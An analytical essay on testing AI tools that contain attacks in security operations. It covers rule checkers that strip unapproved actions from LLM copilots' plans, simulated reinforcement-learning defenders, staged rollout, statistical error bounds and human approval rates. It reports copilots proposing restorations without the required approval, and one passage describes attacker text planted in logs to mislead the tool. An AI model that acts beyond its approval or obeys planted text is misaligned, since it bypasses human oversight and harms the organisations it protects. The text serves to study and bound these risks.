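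A SOC that writes its approval policy into a copilot's instructions therefore can't assume the copilot will follow it. Instructions that work with one model may also backfire with its replacement, so the SOC would have to retest them after every model change.

### One plan, step by step

The checker is ordinary software with fixed rules, so it always treats the same plan the same way. It can add a required action or a missing earlier step, or remove an unapproved action.

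Suppose the copilot in the invented hospital proposes only "restore host" for the encrypted file server. The checker first finds no signs of a remote command line, so it doesn't add isolation. It then applies the evidence rule, inserts "collect forensics" before the restoration and records that the plan had the wrong order. Finally, it finds no approval for the restoration, so it removes that action and records that too. The analyst receives a plan containing only "collect forensics" and can propose the restoration again once the manager has approved it.

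In the 800 real plans, though, only the two approval rules took effect. None of the incidents contained the remote command line that the first rule looks for, and neither model proposed restoring a computer without collecting evidence first. All 466 corrections removed actions, 431 of them restorations and 35 isolations. Barbieri and colleagues also tried a larger set of 14 actions and 18 rules on the same incidents, and 17 of the rules took effect. They kept those results separate from the models' scores, so the results show that the checker can apply a richer policy, but not how often models would break it.

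These violations may be less serious than they appear, because a model could only reply with a list of actions and had no way to mark one as waiting for approval. A copilot that sensibly expected the analyst to ask the manager about restoration would still have broken the rule. The researchers also tried a milder setting in which the checker keeps each unapproved action and marks it for a person to decide. This preserves good suggestions, but it would have sent people 466 requests over the 800 plans. Removing the actions avoids those requests but risks everyone forgetting a restoration the hospital needs.

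Neither setting can detect when an authorised action is a mistake. The checker compares types of action and doesn't examine which machine an action would affect. If the manager has approved an isolation, it would pass a plan to isolate either the billing computer or the medication server. It also cannot determine whether the attack is real.

### Why the analysts had a perfect record

Barbieri and colleagues ran the analysts' responses to the same 200 incidents through the checker and found no violations. The study isn't enough to conclude that people follow policy and language models don't.

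The researchers reconstructed the analysts' responses from 1,147 tasks in the case records. They used fixed keyword rules to match each task to one of the five actions. About half of the matches relied on a single keyword, and no task matched restoration. The researchers had no approval logs, so they used the same rules to infer approvals. If the records showed that an analyst had isolated a computer, they counted the isolation as approved.

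Since only the rules on isolation and restoration took effect, the analysts had almost no way to break a rule. An analyst who isolated a payment server without phoning anyone would have had no recorded violations, the same as one who waited for permission.

The inferred approvals probably helped the models too. According to the records, analysts isolated a computer in all but nine of the 200 incidents, and the checker removed eight or nine isolations from each set of 200 plans. It therefore seems to have removed isolations only where the analysts had not isolated anything, and to have allowed hundreds of others because an analyst later did the same. In a live incident, the copilot writes its plan before anyone has approved anything, so the checker would block nearly every isolation until someone approved it.

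A similar problem affects the finding that the checker removed 466 actions without lowering the plans' agreement with the analysts' recorded tasks. Removing these actions could not have lowered the agreement, because the analysts recorded no restorations and the 35 isolations came from incidents in which no analyst had isolated a computer. The result also doesn't show whether the restorations were bad ideas, since another team may have restored some of the computers later without adding a task to the case.

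The agreement scores are hard to interpret. The published counts imply that the analysts' records list the same three actions in 191 of the 200 incidents: collecting evidence, isolating the computer and resetting administrators' passwords. In the other nine, they list only collecting evidence. A playbook that always ran those three steps would have matched the analysts perfectly in 191 cases without using any information from the logs.

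The models fell short of this mainly because they left out the password reset in 515 of the 764 plans where the analysts' records included it. That omission could have let the attacker back in if the attacker had an administrator's password, but otherwise it may have spared the company an unnecessary interruption. Experts would need to review each case to tell which applied.

The study is good evidence for the fairly narrow conclusion that a fixed checker can enforce an approval rule whichever model writes the plan, while written instructions may fail. It would be stronger evidence about people if the SOC had supplied its approval logs. It did not measure the consequences of wrong actions, because nobody carried out the plans.

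### Agents that defend simulated networks

Simulations let researchers see what happens when an agent carries out its decisions. The best-known series of such tests is the Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation (CAGE) challenges, supported by a defence research programme of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes the aim of the wider research as fully autonomous defence with less need for human intervention.

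Most of the agents use reinforcement learning, which means they play the simulation many times and gradually favour the actions that earn better scores. The simulated networks are small. The second challenge had 13 computers in three subnets, according to *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026). The fourth challenge, from 2024, divides a larger network among five defending agents, which can investigate a computer, remove malware from it, restore it or set up decoys.

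Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, examined the fourth challenge and the two defenders that researchers usually compare their own with, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. A defender loses points when simulated users lose work or can't reach a service, and when the attacker does damage. In 100 runs, KEEP lost an average of 187 points and H-MARL Expert 136, compared with 6,593 for a defender that did nothing. KEEP therefore prevented about 97 per cent of the loss and H-MARL Expert about 98 per cent.

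KEEP achieved this with a lot of unnecessary work. It restored about 77 machines per run, but only 45.6 per cent of them held an attacker just before the restoration finished, so about 42 restorations per run were unneeded. Choosing machines at random would probably have done much worse, at 18.9 per cent. H-MARL Expert's developers report that 73 per cent of its restorations and malware removals were correct, compared with about 33 per cent for KEEP on a very similar measure.

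A real hospital would notice 42 unneeded restorations, but the simulator deducts one point for each restoration, whichever machine it affects and whether or not the attacker was there. The challenge's published scoring tables don't list this penalty, although it makes up 41 per cent of KEEP's losses. Without it, KEEP would have lost about 110 points and H-MARL Expert about 99, a much smaller gap. If the penalty were ten points and the defenders behaved in the same way, KEEP would have lost about 884 and H-MARL Expert about 471. The gap therefore depends largely on the size of the penalty that the simulator's designers chose.

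The CAGE scores partly measure the consequences of wrong actions, since they count users' lost work and unavailable services as well as a penalty for each restoration. But they don't separate the harm done by unneeded actions from the harm done by the attacker. Because the penalty is the same for every restoration, it also can't reflect the difference between restoring a receptionist's laptop and restoring the only server with current prescriptions.

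The results also depend heavily on the attacker. When Rice and colleagues made the simulated attacker move faster and concentrate on causing damage, both defenders lost about six times as many points. In the second challenge, *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that a slightly altered attacker worsened the score of a defender from Cardiff University by 1,982 per cent in the worst case, roughly a twentyfold increase in its losses. The researchers were proposing a rival defender, so they had an interest in finding weaknesses in the older one. The drop is still a reason for caution, given its size and the fact that real attackers change their methods far more than this one did.

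KEEP's results varied considerably even against the same attacker in the same scenario, because it chooses partly at random. Two sets of 100 runs with an identical defender differed by up to 14.9 points, while only 4.65 points separated the top two entries in the original competition. Small differences in published scores are therefore a weak reason to prefer one defender over another.

Rice and colleagues also tested a supervisor, a program that knew exactly which machines the attacker controlled and ordered the agents to restore them. Against the more damaging attacker, only 60.5 per cent of its orders to KEEP and 35.8 per cent of its orders to H-MARL Expert took effect, because the simulator silently discards almost any order that arrives while an agent is busy. When the supervisor waited until the agent was free, about 99 per cent of its orders took effect. This is a fault in the simulator,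 but anyone who expects a manager to overrule an agent should check how the product handles an order that arrives during another action.

Rice and colleagues know of no defensive agent in live use that learned its responses through reinforcement learning. The CAGE results are mainly a warning to hospitals and energy companies that an agent can protect a network well overall while getting more than half of its most disruptive actions wrong.

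### Language models that plan a whole recovery

A reinforcement-learning agent needs a simulator of the network it will defend, and few organisations have one. In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025) instead have a language model predict the results of its own suggestions. They trained the model, which is small enough for an organisation to run on its own hardware, on 68,000 examples of incidents and suitable responses.

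At each step, the model generates three possible actions, predicts how the rest of the recovery would go after each one, and chooses the action with the shortest predicted recovery. Recovery is complete when the attack is contained, its extent is known, the evidence is preserved, the attacker is out, the weakness is fixed and services are running again.

Having the model suggest several actions makes it more likely that at least one is useful. If each suggestion independently has a probability *h* of being useless, the probability that all *N* are useless is *h*^*N*. With *h* at 30 per cent and three suggestions, that is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. But the model also has to pick out the useful suggestion, using the same knowledge that produced the useless ones. The researchers found that extra suggestions reduced useless actions more slowly than the formula predicts. They attribute this to running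 only three imagined recoveries per suggestion, to save time.

In a test on records of 25 incidents with known correct responses, the method took an average of 13.5 steps to recover, compared with 16.2 for Gemini 2.5, the best of three much larger models. Its plans failed to complete the recovery in 3.0 per cent of cases, compared with 3.3 per cent for Gemini, a difference that could be due to chance.

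The plans still seem to contain many wasted steps. The method takes 13.5 steps on average, while the one correct response that the paper prints in full has six. The paper reports that 8.4 per cent of actions were ineffective, but this figure may really be a count of wasted steps. For each of the four models, subtracting the reported percentage from the average recovery time leaves almost exactly five. If the figure is a count, more than half of the method's steps achieved nothing.

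Hammar and colleagues measured the consequences of a wrong action only as lost time. An action that includes unnecessary work counts as two steps instead of one, whether the extra work is a second look at a log or the isolation of a healthy server. Recovery time is also counted in steps, so the results don't show how many minutes a service would be down. The formal definition of a hallucinated action covers actions that make no progress but not those that make matters worse. In the printed example, the correct response copies an infected server's hard drive and then wipes it. A plan that wiped the wrong drive could do far more harm than a count of extra steps would show.

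The researchers acknowledge that the method still makes mistakes and recommend that, in most cases, a person check its actions before they are carried out. They say the main next step is to test it with working security staff. Such a trial could record how often staff reject a proposed action and why, which would be much more informative than another comparison of step counts.

Other researchers have tested language models in tabletop exercises, in which a team talks through an invented incident. In one system, AutoBnB, several AI agents play Backdoors & Breaches, a card game for training incident responders. *AgentBnB* (2025), which describes a later version for human players, reports that AutoBnB's agents uncovered the complete attack in up to 36 per cent of attempts. Xu and colleagues mention another successor, AutoBnB-RAG, whose agents can look up outside information during the game.

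The 36 per cent is a low score for a game designed to train people, although a human team's score would make it easier to interpret. It measures whether the agents worked out what the attacker had done, so it is closer to a test of investigation than of response. Bad decisions in the game also don't cut anyone off from medical records or bank accounts, as they could in a real incident.

### Automatic containment in live use

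Evidence from customers' networks could fill this gap, because automatic containment already happens there. Rice and colleagues note that companies use playbooks that isolate or rebuild computers without human involvement. Vendors are also starting to sell response services that use language models, and Hammar and colleagues cite one from IBM as an early example.

Research on guided response at Microsoft comes closer to live use than the laboratory tests do. In 2024, Microsoft researchers described a system in the Defender security product that suggests containment actions to analysts, based on how analysts handled earlier incidents. They evaluated it through internal tests, reviews by security experts and customer feedback. This is useful evidence of whether experienced people agree with the suggestions, but weaker evidence for letting a tool act alone, because an analyst can reject a bad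 suggestion before it does any harm. Agreement with past decisions also doesn't show how much harm wrongly isolating a system would have done, and those decisions may have been wrong.

Figures from suppliers of automatic containment tools need the same scrutiny. Suppliers have good reason to publish how many attacks their tools stopped and how many minutes they saved, but neither figure shows how many uncompromised computers the tools isolated by mistake.

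A low rate of reversals would be better evidence, though it can also mislead. Suppose a supplier reports that its tool isolated 10,000 computers last year and that customers reversed only 50 isolations, or 0.5 per cent. If 9,900 of the computers were laptops and 100 were servers, and 30 of the reversals were of servers, customers reversed 0.2 per cent of the laptop isolations but 30 per cent of the server isolations. Given these figures, a bank could reasonably let the tool isolate laptops but not payment servers.

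Even the detailed figures would miss some mistakes. An employee whose laptop stops working on Friday evening may simply collect a new one on Monday, and the supplier would count the isolation as correct. The figures could also count some correct isolations as mistakes, since staff reconnect a computer after cleaning it. To tell correct isolations from mistaken ones, someone has to check a sample of isolated machines for signs of a real attack.

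Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers and concluded that the field has built agents that can act but has not bounded their authority or made their behaviour auditable. Without a reliable record of what an agent did and why, an outside reviewer can't count its wrong actions or estimate the harm they caused.

Suppliers could publish better evidence without much extra effort. Their software sends the commands that isolate and reconnect a computer, so they could report how long each type of machine stayed offline. Customers would have to add what happened during that time, such as how many card payments failed or how many patients received a drug late.

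## Testing a tool on one's own incidents before it may act

A company can measure how often a tool would isolate the wrong machine on its own network by testing it on its own incidents, and give it more authority only as results come in. Published tests and suppliers' figures can't provide that rate. Within a year or two, such testing can show that a tool makes fewer than one mistake in 100 actions, but realistically not fewer than one in 100,000. For some actions, the company therefore has to limit the harm of a mistake instead.

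A hypothetical bank with several hundred branches wants an AI tool to isolate a branch's server when an intruder is active on it. Each wrong isolation costs $20,000 on average, because counter staff cannot serve customers until someone reconnects the server.

### A claim that a test can settle

The bank needs to test a claim about one action on one class of system, for example that when the tool decides to isolate a branch server, an intruder is active on that server at least 99 times out of 100. "The tool is good at containment" is too vague to test. Good results for branch servers would not justify letting the tool disable accounts or isolate a payment gateway. The bank also needs a claim about missed attacks, because a tool could meet the first standard by isolating almost nothing.

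The team has to define what counts as a wrong isolation before it sees any results. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analysed 115 million network alerts from the SOC of a US supercomputing centre. At least 27 per cent concerned attacks that failed, and another 49 per cent correctly matched a detection rule but had a legitimate explanation. Suppose an attacker guesses passwords on a bank's branch server for an hour and never gets in. The attack was real, but isolating the server would have closed the branch's counters needlessly. Unless the bank has decided in advance how to classify such cases, whoever scores the test can count the isolation as either right or wrong.

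With the claim written down, the bank takes the tool through four stages:

| Stage | What the team records | Who judges the right answer | What stops progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past incidents | The tool's decision, its evidence and its version | Two investigators with the full case file | The tool misses a kind of attack the bank has already suffered |
| Shadow running | The tool's decision and the analyst's, each with its time | Two reviewers who see neither decision | Too many errors, gaps in the record, or any ability to change a system |
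| Action after approval | The proposal, the person's answer, time offline and losses | The same reviewers, after examining the server | Too many wrong proposals, or a server that staff can't reconnect quickly |
| Action alone, within limits | Every isolation, reversal and loss | The same reviewers, with branch staff reporting the effects | A spent loss budget, or an untested change to the tool |

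*Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) proposes a similar order for tools that write database searches for analysts: test data, replays of old incidents, simulated attacks, a shadow pilot and then limited live use. Managers decide at set points whether the tool may advance, and reasons to stop include missing audit logs, excessive privileges and no way to undo the deployment. The proposal covers tools that only read data, and it includes no results from live use. The case for this order therefore rests mostly on the common sense of running the cheapest and safest tests first.

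### Replaying past incidents

In a replay, the team runs the tool on closed cases as if they were new. The tool should have access only to the records that existed when the alert arrived, without the analyst's notes, and should have to search for the evidence on its own. If the bank has kept its logs, it can feed them through a working SIEM, as Tsegai and colleagues did.

The main weakness is that there are few attacks to test on. Yang and colleagues' supercomputing centre recorded only 11 successful attacks in the roughly four years that produced the 115 million alerts. A tool that misses five of 11 is clearly unsuitable, but one that catches all 11 may have been lucky. The case files can also be wrong. If an analyst closed a real attack as harmless, the replay will count the tool's correct detection as an error. Reviewers should therefore re-examine some cases where the tool and the analyst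 agreed, as well as those where they differed.

The team may also be tempted to try dozens of settings on the same old cases and report the best result, but with enough attempts, some setting will do well by chance. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, measured how much this matters for a system that silences false heart-rhythm alarms in intensive care. When they corrected for having considered 885 combinations of settings, only one of 15 test runs met their standard of proof. When they used separate data to choose which settings to consider, eight did. The bank can likewise choose its settings on half of the old cases and test them on the other half.

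### Shadow running and the base rate

In shadow running, the tool decides on live cases without acting, and the team compares its decisions with what people did. The tool should have read-only access. When Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) introduced their investigation agent in a university's SOC, as described in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, they gave it only read-only functions, so a bad run could waste an investigation but could not change any system. The prototype in *AgentSOC* (2026) also ranks containment options, and it includes a dry-run mode with a full audit log for similar reasons.

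The bank's analysts should not see the tool's decisions during this stage, because they might follow them and seem to agree with the tool more than they really do. Exact times also matter, because if an analyst isolates a server at 10:05 and the tool decides at 10:10 that it needs isolating, the tool may just be reacting to the analyst's action.

Live alerts also contain far fewer attacks than most test sets, so at the same error rates a larger share of a tool's flags will be false. Suppose the bank's SOC receives 10,000 alerts, of which 50 are real attacks. The tool catches 90 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 9,950 harmless alerts. It therefore flags 45 real attacks and 199 harmless alerts, which means only 18 per cent of its flags are right.

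Axelsson (2000) applied this argument to intrusion detection and illustrated it with a medical test. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and the test is 99 per cent accurate, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill. Yang and colleagues found that about 0.01 per cent of the alerts they studied, also about one in 10,000, were associated with successful attacks. At that rate, the bank's tool would flag more than 200 harmless alerts for every real one.

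The tool may be good enough for triage even though only 18 per cent of the alerts it flags are real. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes a rate of 12 alerts an hour for an analyst. At that rate, checking the 244 flagged alerts would take about 20 hours, compared with 833 hours for all 10,000. But 18 per cent is far too low for isolation. If the tool isolated a branch server for every flag, the 199 false flags would cost the bank almost $4 million.

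To be right 99 times in 100, as the bank claims, while still acting on 45 attacks, the tool could wrongly isolate a server for only about one in 22,000 harmless alerts. The bank should therefore require much stronger evidence for isolating a server than for flagging an alert, and score the two decisions separately. The tool will then isolate fewer of the servers under attack, and people will have to deal with the rest.

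### Finding attacks among the closed alerts

The tool in this example closes 9,756 alerts, five of which are real attacks. Checking the 244 flagged alerts would not reveal those five. Someone has to examine closed alerts too, including some that the analyst on shift also considered harmless.

Reports of missed attacks can be confusing because the miss rate can be calculated in two ways. The five missed attacks are 0.05 per cent of the alerts the tool closed but 10 per cent of all the attacks, and a supplier could truthfully advertise either figure. Syed and Yasaei treat the two measures separately. They set a limit of 5 per cent on the share of silenced alarms that were genuine, and report that the system silenced 1.5 per cent of all genuine alarms.

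A small random sample of closed alerts is unlikely to include a missed attack. If the bank's reviewers check 300 of the 9,756, which takes 25 hours at 12 an hour, they have only about a 14 per cent chance of seeing even one of the five attacks. Finding none would be weak reassurance, because up to 1 per cent of closed alerts could still plausibly be attacks. At that rate, the tool would have missed 97 attacks and caught less than a third of the total. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five, the reviewers would have to check about 4,400 alerts.

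Checking closed alerts is much more efficient when the team concentrates on those where missed attacks are likely or would do most damage. If 600 of the closed alerts concern servers and four of the five missed attacks are among them, checking 300 of those 600 gives a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one. The team should also check alerts that the tool closed after its searches returned nothing, the situation in which Tsegai and colleagues' simplest agent dismissed most attacks. It should still check a few randomly chosen alerts from the rest, in case it has guessed wrongly about where the tool fails.

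A sample of closed alerts cannot include an attack that raised no alert. Network alerts could not have detected four of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues studied, though other software may have caught some of these, since the data covered only one kind of monitoring. The gaps can also grow. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that the exceptions security teams add to detection rules to suppress false alarms accumulate and persist. An exception added for a backup job five years ago may now hide an intruder from every tool that depends on the rule. To find such attacks, the bank needs other sources, such as fraud reports, outside warnings and simulated attacks.

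### Acting with approval

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026), which describes a response agent, lists five concerns that security chiefs raise before authorising one: the consequences of false positives, whether staff can reverse an action, how to test containment safely, the audit record, and when a person must step in. Shadow running gives an early estimate of false positives but can't show whether reversal works in practice.

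In the approval stage, the tool isolates a real server after a named person has authorised it. The bank then learns how long the counters stay closed, whether the server reconnects cleanly and whether $20,000 was a fair estimate. The bank could sensibly begin by isolating a few healthy servers outside opening hours, which tests the command and its reversal without waiting for an attack.

The team should record each of the tool's proposals before the approver responds. Suppose the tool proposes 100 isolations and the approver rejects the ten that are wrong. If the bank counts only the 90 that went ahead, the tool appears to make no errors, when its error rate is 10 per cent. The bank may then let the tool act alone, with no approver to stop the wrong isolations.

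Approval doesn't prove that a proposal was right, either. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts reused their agent's output in the closing report in more than 90 per cent of cases. This is good evidence that experienced staff found the output useful and easy to check, but an analyst can also copy a wrong conclusion. The bank's reviewers should therefore examine the server itself for signs of an intruder and reach their own conclusion before they learn what the tool and the approver decided.

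An outside provider may struggle to review the tool's decisions alone. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, note that such providers have limited visibility into their clients' business processes. A provider's analyst could easily mistake the bank's own software installation for an attack, agree with the tool's wrong decision to isolate a machine, and record that decision as correct. At least one reviewer should know how the bank's branches work.

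### What a clean record proves

Suppose the reviewers have now judged 300 of the tool's decisions to isolate a server, some from shadow running and some from the approval stage, and found no mistakes. The tool could still make mistakes and have been lucky so far. If its true error rate is *p* and the decisions are independent, the chance of *n* correct decisions in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

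(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, 300 isolation decisions without an error support the claim that the error rate is below 1 per cent, and 3,000 support the claim that it is below 0.1 per cent. If the tool makes four such decisions a week, the bank needs about 1.4 years to collect 300 and about 14 years to collect 3,000. The tool's true error rate may be much lower than the bound, but there are not yet enough decisions to establish that.

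One error in 300 decisions raises the bound from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent, because the bound with one error in *n* decisions is about 4.7/*n*. The bank would then need another 174 decisions without a mistake, almost ten months' worth, before it could claim "below 1 per cent" again.

The rule also helps in judging advice about how long to test. Aaron Bugal of Sophos, a company that sells outsourced security monitoring, told the technology magazine PCQuest that the first 90 to 180 days are especially important for reviewing an autonomous system's decisions. That period could yield thousands of triage decisions to review but, at the bank, only about 50 to 100 isolation decisions. If the bank found no errors, it could claim only that the error rate was below 6 per cent with 50 decisions, or below 3 per cent with 100.

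For missed attacks, the evidence accumulates even more slowly. A tool that caught all 11 of the attacks at Yang and colleagues' centre could still miss up to 24 per cent of similar ones. (The exact formula is better than 3/*n* for such a small number.)

Testing for longer does not solve the problem when the acceptable error rate is extremely low. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined software for uses such as aircraft control, where a common requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In their analysis, an assessor who starts with no opinion about the software and assumes a constant failure rate should, after *t* hours without failure, give it only a 50 per cent chance of running for another *t* hours without failure. The software must therefore have already run for a billion hours, or about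 114,000 years, without failing to have an even chance of doing so for a billion more. By the same reasoning, 75 clean weeks at the bank give only an even chance that the next 75 will be clean.

Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, increasing testing almost 12-fold lengthened the estimated time to the next failure less than fourfold. Testers tend to find and remove common faults early, and the remaining ones may each cause a failure only once in many years. An assessor can have more confidence than the test alone supports only by starting with a strong belief that the software is reliable, and that belief needs its own evidence.

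This is a minor obstacle for laptops and even for the bank's branch servers, where an error rate of 1 per cent may be tolerable, but a serious one for actions that could injure someone or black out a town. To show that a tool wrongly isolates control-room workstations less than once in 100,000 decisions, an energy company would need 300,000 decisions without an error, which would take more than 5,000 years at one a week. Safety engineers have long recognised this problem. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that it can hardly demonstrate reliability this high.

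Littlewood and Strigini's most practical suggestion is to design the system around the software so that the software doesn't need to be that reliable. UK nuclear guidance at the time did not allow anyone to assume a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. For the energy company, the equivalent would be a second control-room screen that the tool cannot disconnect.

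### A limit on reliance before proof

The bank doesn't have to wait 14 years before it lets the tool act. It can decide how much it is willing to lose while it gathers evidence, and limit the number of actions accordingly:

allowed actions = loss budget / (upper bound × cost per wrong action)

With a loss budget of $50,000, an upper bound of 1 per cent and a cost of $20,000 per wrong action, the tool may isolate 50,000 / (0.01 × 20,000) = 250 servers without approval. At four a week, that is a little over a year. The allowance depends directly on how many clean decisions the bank has already collected:

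| Clean decisions so far | Time to collect them | Upper bound | Isolations allowed without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15 weeks | 5% | 50 |
| 300 | 1.4 years | 1% | 250 |
| 3,000 | 14 years | 0.1% | 2,500 |

If the first 250 isolations are all clean, the bank will have 550 clean decisions, the bound will fall to about 0.55 per cent, and a new budget of $50,000 would allow another 458 isolations. Researchers on self-driving vehicles use a similar method, which *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calls "confidence bootstrapping". Developers expand use in stages, so that the risk is small at first and safe operation gradually strengthens the case for wider use.

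The budget covers the average loss at the highest error rate the bound allows, so the bank could still lose more. If the true error rate is 1 per cent, 250 isolations will produce 2.5 wrong ones on average, but the chance of four or more, which would cost at least $80,000, is 24 per cent. A bank that wants to be 95 per cent sure of staying within $50,000 can afford only two wrong isolations and should allow 82 isolations instead of 250.

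The formula limits the harm but does not show whether the tool is worth using. To judge that, the bank has to compare the losses with the damage that faster isolation prevents, as the *C*/(*C* + *D*) rule does. Neither that rule nor a loss budget is suitable for an action that could injure someone.

Managers rather than the security team should decide the size of the budget. They should agree on it in advance, because a team that has just spent $50,000 on mistakes will find reasons to ask for another $50,000.

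### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three assumes that the tool stays the same, its errors are independent and future cases resemble past ones. None of these assumptions fully holds for an AI tool in a SOC.

A model update can change the tool suddenly, often without any change that users can see. Staff can also change it. Banstola and colleagues let analysts edit the agent's instructions, and the analysts kept several named versions and switched between them. This made the agent more useful, but each version could have its own error rate. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a correction may introduce a worse fault than the one it removes.

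De La Cruz and colleagues therefore recommend checking reliability again after every model upgrade and every change to the data format or search templates. The bank could ask the supplier to keep the version fixed during the test, and it could rerun the replay whenever anything changes. If the new version decides old cases just as well, the earlier record still has some value, but the bank shouldn't simply continue the count from 300.

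It is hard to estimate how much old evidence is worth after a tool's software changes. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through an example in which a self-driving vehicle moves to a new operating area. After 200 trips or similar scenarios there without failure, a cautious assessor with no earlier record would have 84 per cent confidence in the vehicle. A record of 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old area would raise that only to about 90 per cent, and a longer record from the old area would add very little. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, and the example concerns a change of surroundings rather than software, but the bank should expect its old evidence to lose much of its value in a similar way.

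Counting linked cases as separate tests is probably the most common way to overestimate the evidence. Suppose the 300 clean isolations came from 50 attacks that each hit six branches with the same malware. Once the tool had recognised the malware in one branch, the other five added little evidence. Counting each attack as one trial raises the bound on the error rate from 1 per cent to 6 per cent and cuts the allowance from 250 isolations to 41. Mistakes can also cluster. Forty wrong isolations in one night would cost $800,000, or 16 times the budget, so the bank still needs an hourly cap on isolations.

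A very long clean record can become a reason for doubt. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) calculates how confident a cautious assessor should be when the tests may be related. Confidence grows with the first clean tests, reaches a maximum and then falls towards zero, roughly because the assessor starts to suspect that the tests are all alike and reveal little about other cases. The companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), shows that this doesn't happen if the assessor can reasonably believe that the system might contain no faults at all, which is possible for some simple reactor protection systems but not for a language model. For the bank, 50 varied attacks are therefore better evidence than 300 copies of one.

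Attackers change their methods too, and some will do so in response to the tool. The bank's own activity changes as well, for example when it installs counter software that is new to the tool. Giving more weight to recent cases helps, but it leaves fewer cases to count, so the upper bound rises.

The rule of three applies to errors that occur by chance, so testing a tool on three hundred ordinary cases does not show how it will handle text that an attacker has planted in file names or logs to mislead it. An attacker who finds wording that works can use it every time. De La Cruz and colleagues advise teams to treat planted text as evidence and never as instructions, to test the tool with deliberately misleading material, and, if it fails, to switch off the affected function until new tests succeed. Passing these tests rules out only the tricks that the testers tried, so the tool's permissions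 still have to limit what a successful trick could do.

### Evidence from other organisations and from exercises

Pooling results could shorten the wait. If 20 banks used the same version of the tool and each recorded four isolation decisions a week, they would collect 300 decisions in under four weeks and 3,000 in about nine months. The pooled results could also include attacks that any one bank might meet only once in ten years.

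A tool can be reliable at one bank and not at another. Suppose 20 banks pool their results, with 150 decisions from each. Nineteen banks find no errors, but the last, which uses unusual software, finds six. The pooled error rate is 0.2 per cent, while the rate at that bank is 4 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini argue more generally that experience from elsewhere counts only if the new case belongs to the same population, and that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software systems are.

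The banks should therefore publish results separately for each site and class of system, state the tool's version, and use a shared definition of a wrong isolation. A new member could then find banks like itself and check through its own shadow running whether it gets similar results. Large providers are in the best position to supply such data. Sophos, for example, has more than 60,000 customers for its managed service, and Bugal says it closes over 50 per cent of cases autonomously. If outsiders checked a random sample of those cases, the results would be more useful to a buyer than the 50 per cent figure.

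Exercises are most useful for measuring missed attacks, because the testers know when each attack took place. If the bank's own staff stage 60 varied attacks over a year and the tool catches them all, the rule of three supports a miss rate below 5 per cent for attacks of that kind. The result is weaker evidence that the tool would catch an attacker with a new method, because staff can only stage attacks they have thought of. De La Cruz and colleagues would mix in harmless activity that looks suspicious, which also tests for false alarms. Exercises can expose missing evidence too, and Bugal recommends checking that systems continue to produce useful logs under abnormal loads.

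Independent testing could spare the banks some duplicated work. A laboratory with no stake in sales could test each new version once for all 20 banks, using attacks the supplier hasn't seen. It could repeat the tests within days of an update, far faster than any bank could collect new incidents. Littlewood and Strigini caution that combining good evidence from several sources raises confidence only modestly when the required failure rate is extremely low, but for a target of 1 per cent the gain could be substantial. Each bank would still have to test whatever is specific to its own network, such as a month-end job that rewrites thousands of files on every branch server, which a tool new to the network could mistake for ransomware.

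## When human approval catches a wrong recommendation

Until a tool has a long enough record to act alone, most organisations have a person approve what it proposes. In Darktrace's survey, 70 per cent of respondents described this arrangement. Human approval makes a tool safer only to the extent that the approver notices wrong proposals. Researchers have hardly measured how often security analysts notice them, but studies of automation in other fields and interviews with SOC staff suggest that analysts miss some, and more when they are busy.

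### Two wrong actions a day

Suppose the bank's tool makes 100 recommendations a day, such as isolating a computer or disabling an account, and 5 per cent of them are wrong. An analyst has to approve each one and catches 60 per cent of the wrong ones. The number of wrong actions that pass each day is then

100 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.6) = 2

Over a year, the bank would carry out 730 wrong actions, each with the analyst's approval on record. Without the analyst, it would carry out 1,825, so requiring approval prevents most of them.

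Even a careful analyst could have a catch rate of 60 per cent. Suppose a proper check takes eight minutes, because the analyst has to read the logs and find out what the machine is for. An eight-hour shift has time for 60 such checks, so the analyst has to approve the other 40 recommendations almost on sight. If proper checks catch every error and quick glances catch none, the catch rate is 60 per cent. Changing one assumption at a time shows how quickly it can fall:

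| Situation | Recommendations | Properly checked | Catch rate | Wrong actions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 100 | 60 | 60% | 2 |
| Volume doubles | 200 | 60 | 30% | 7 |
| A live incident takes up half the shift | 100 | 30 | 30% | 3.5 |
| Persuasive explanations hide a third of the errors from a proper check | 100 | 60 | 40% | 3 |
| All three at once | 200 | 30 | 10% | 9 |

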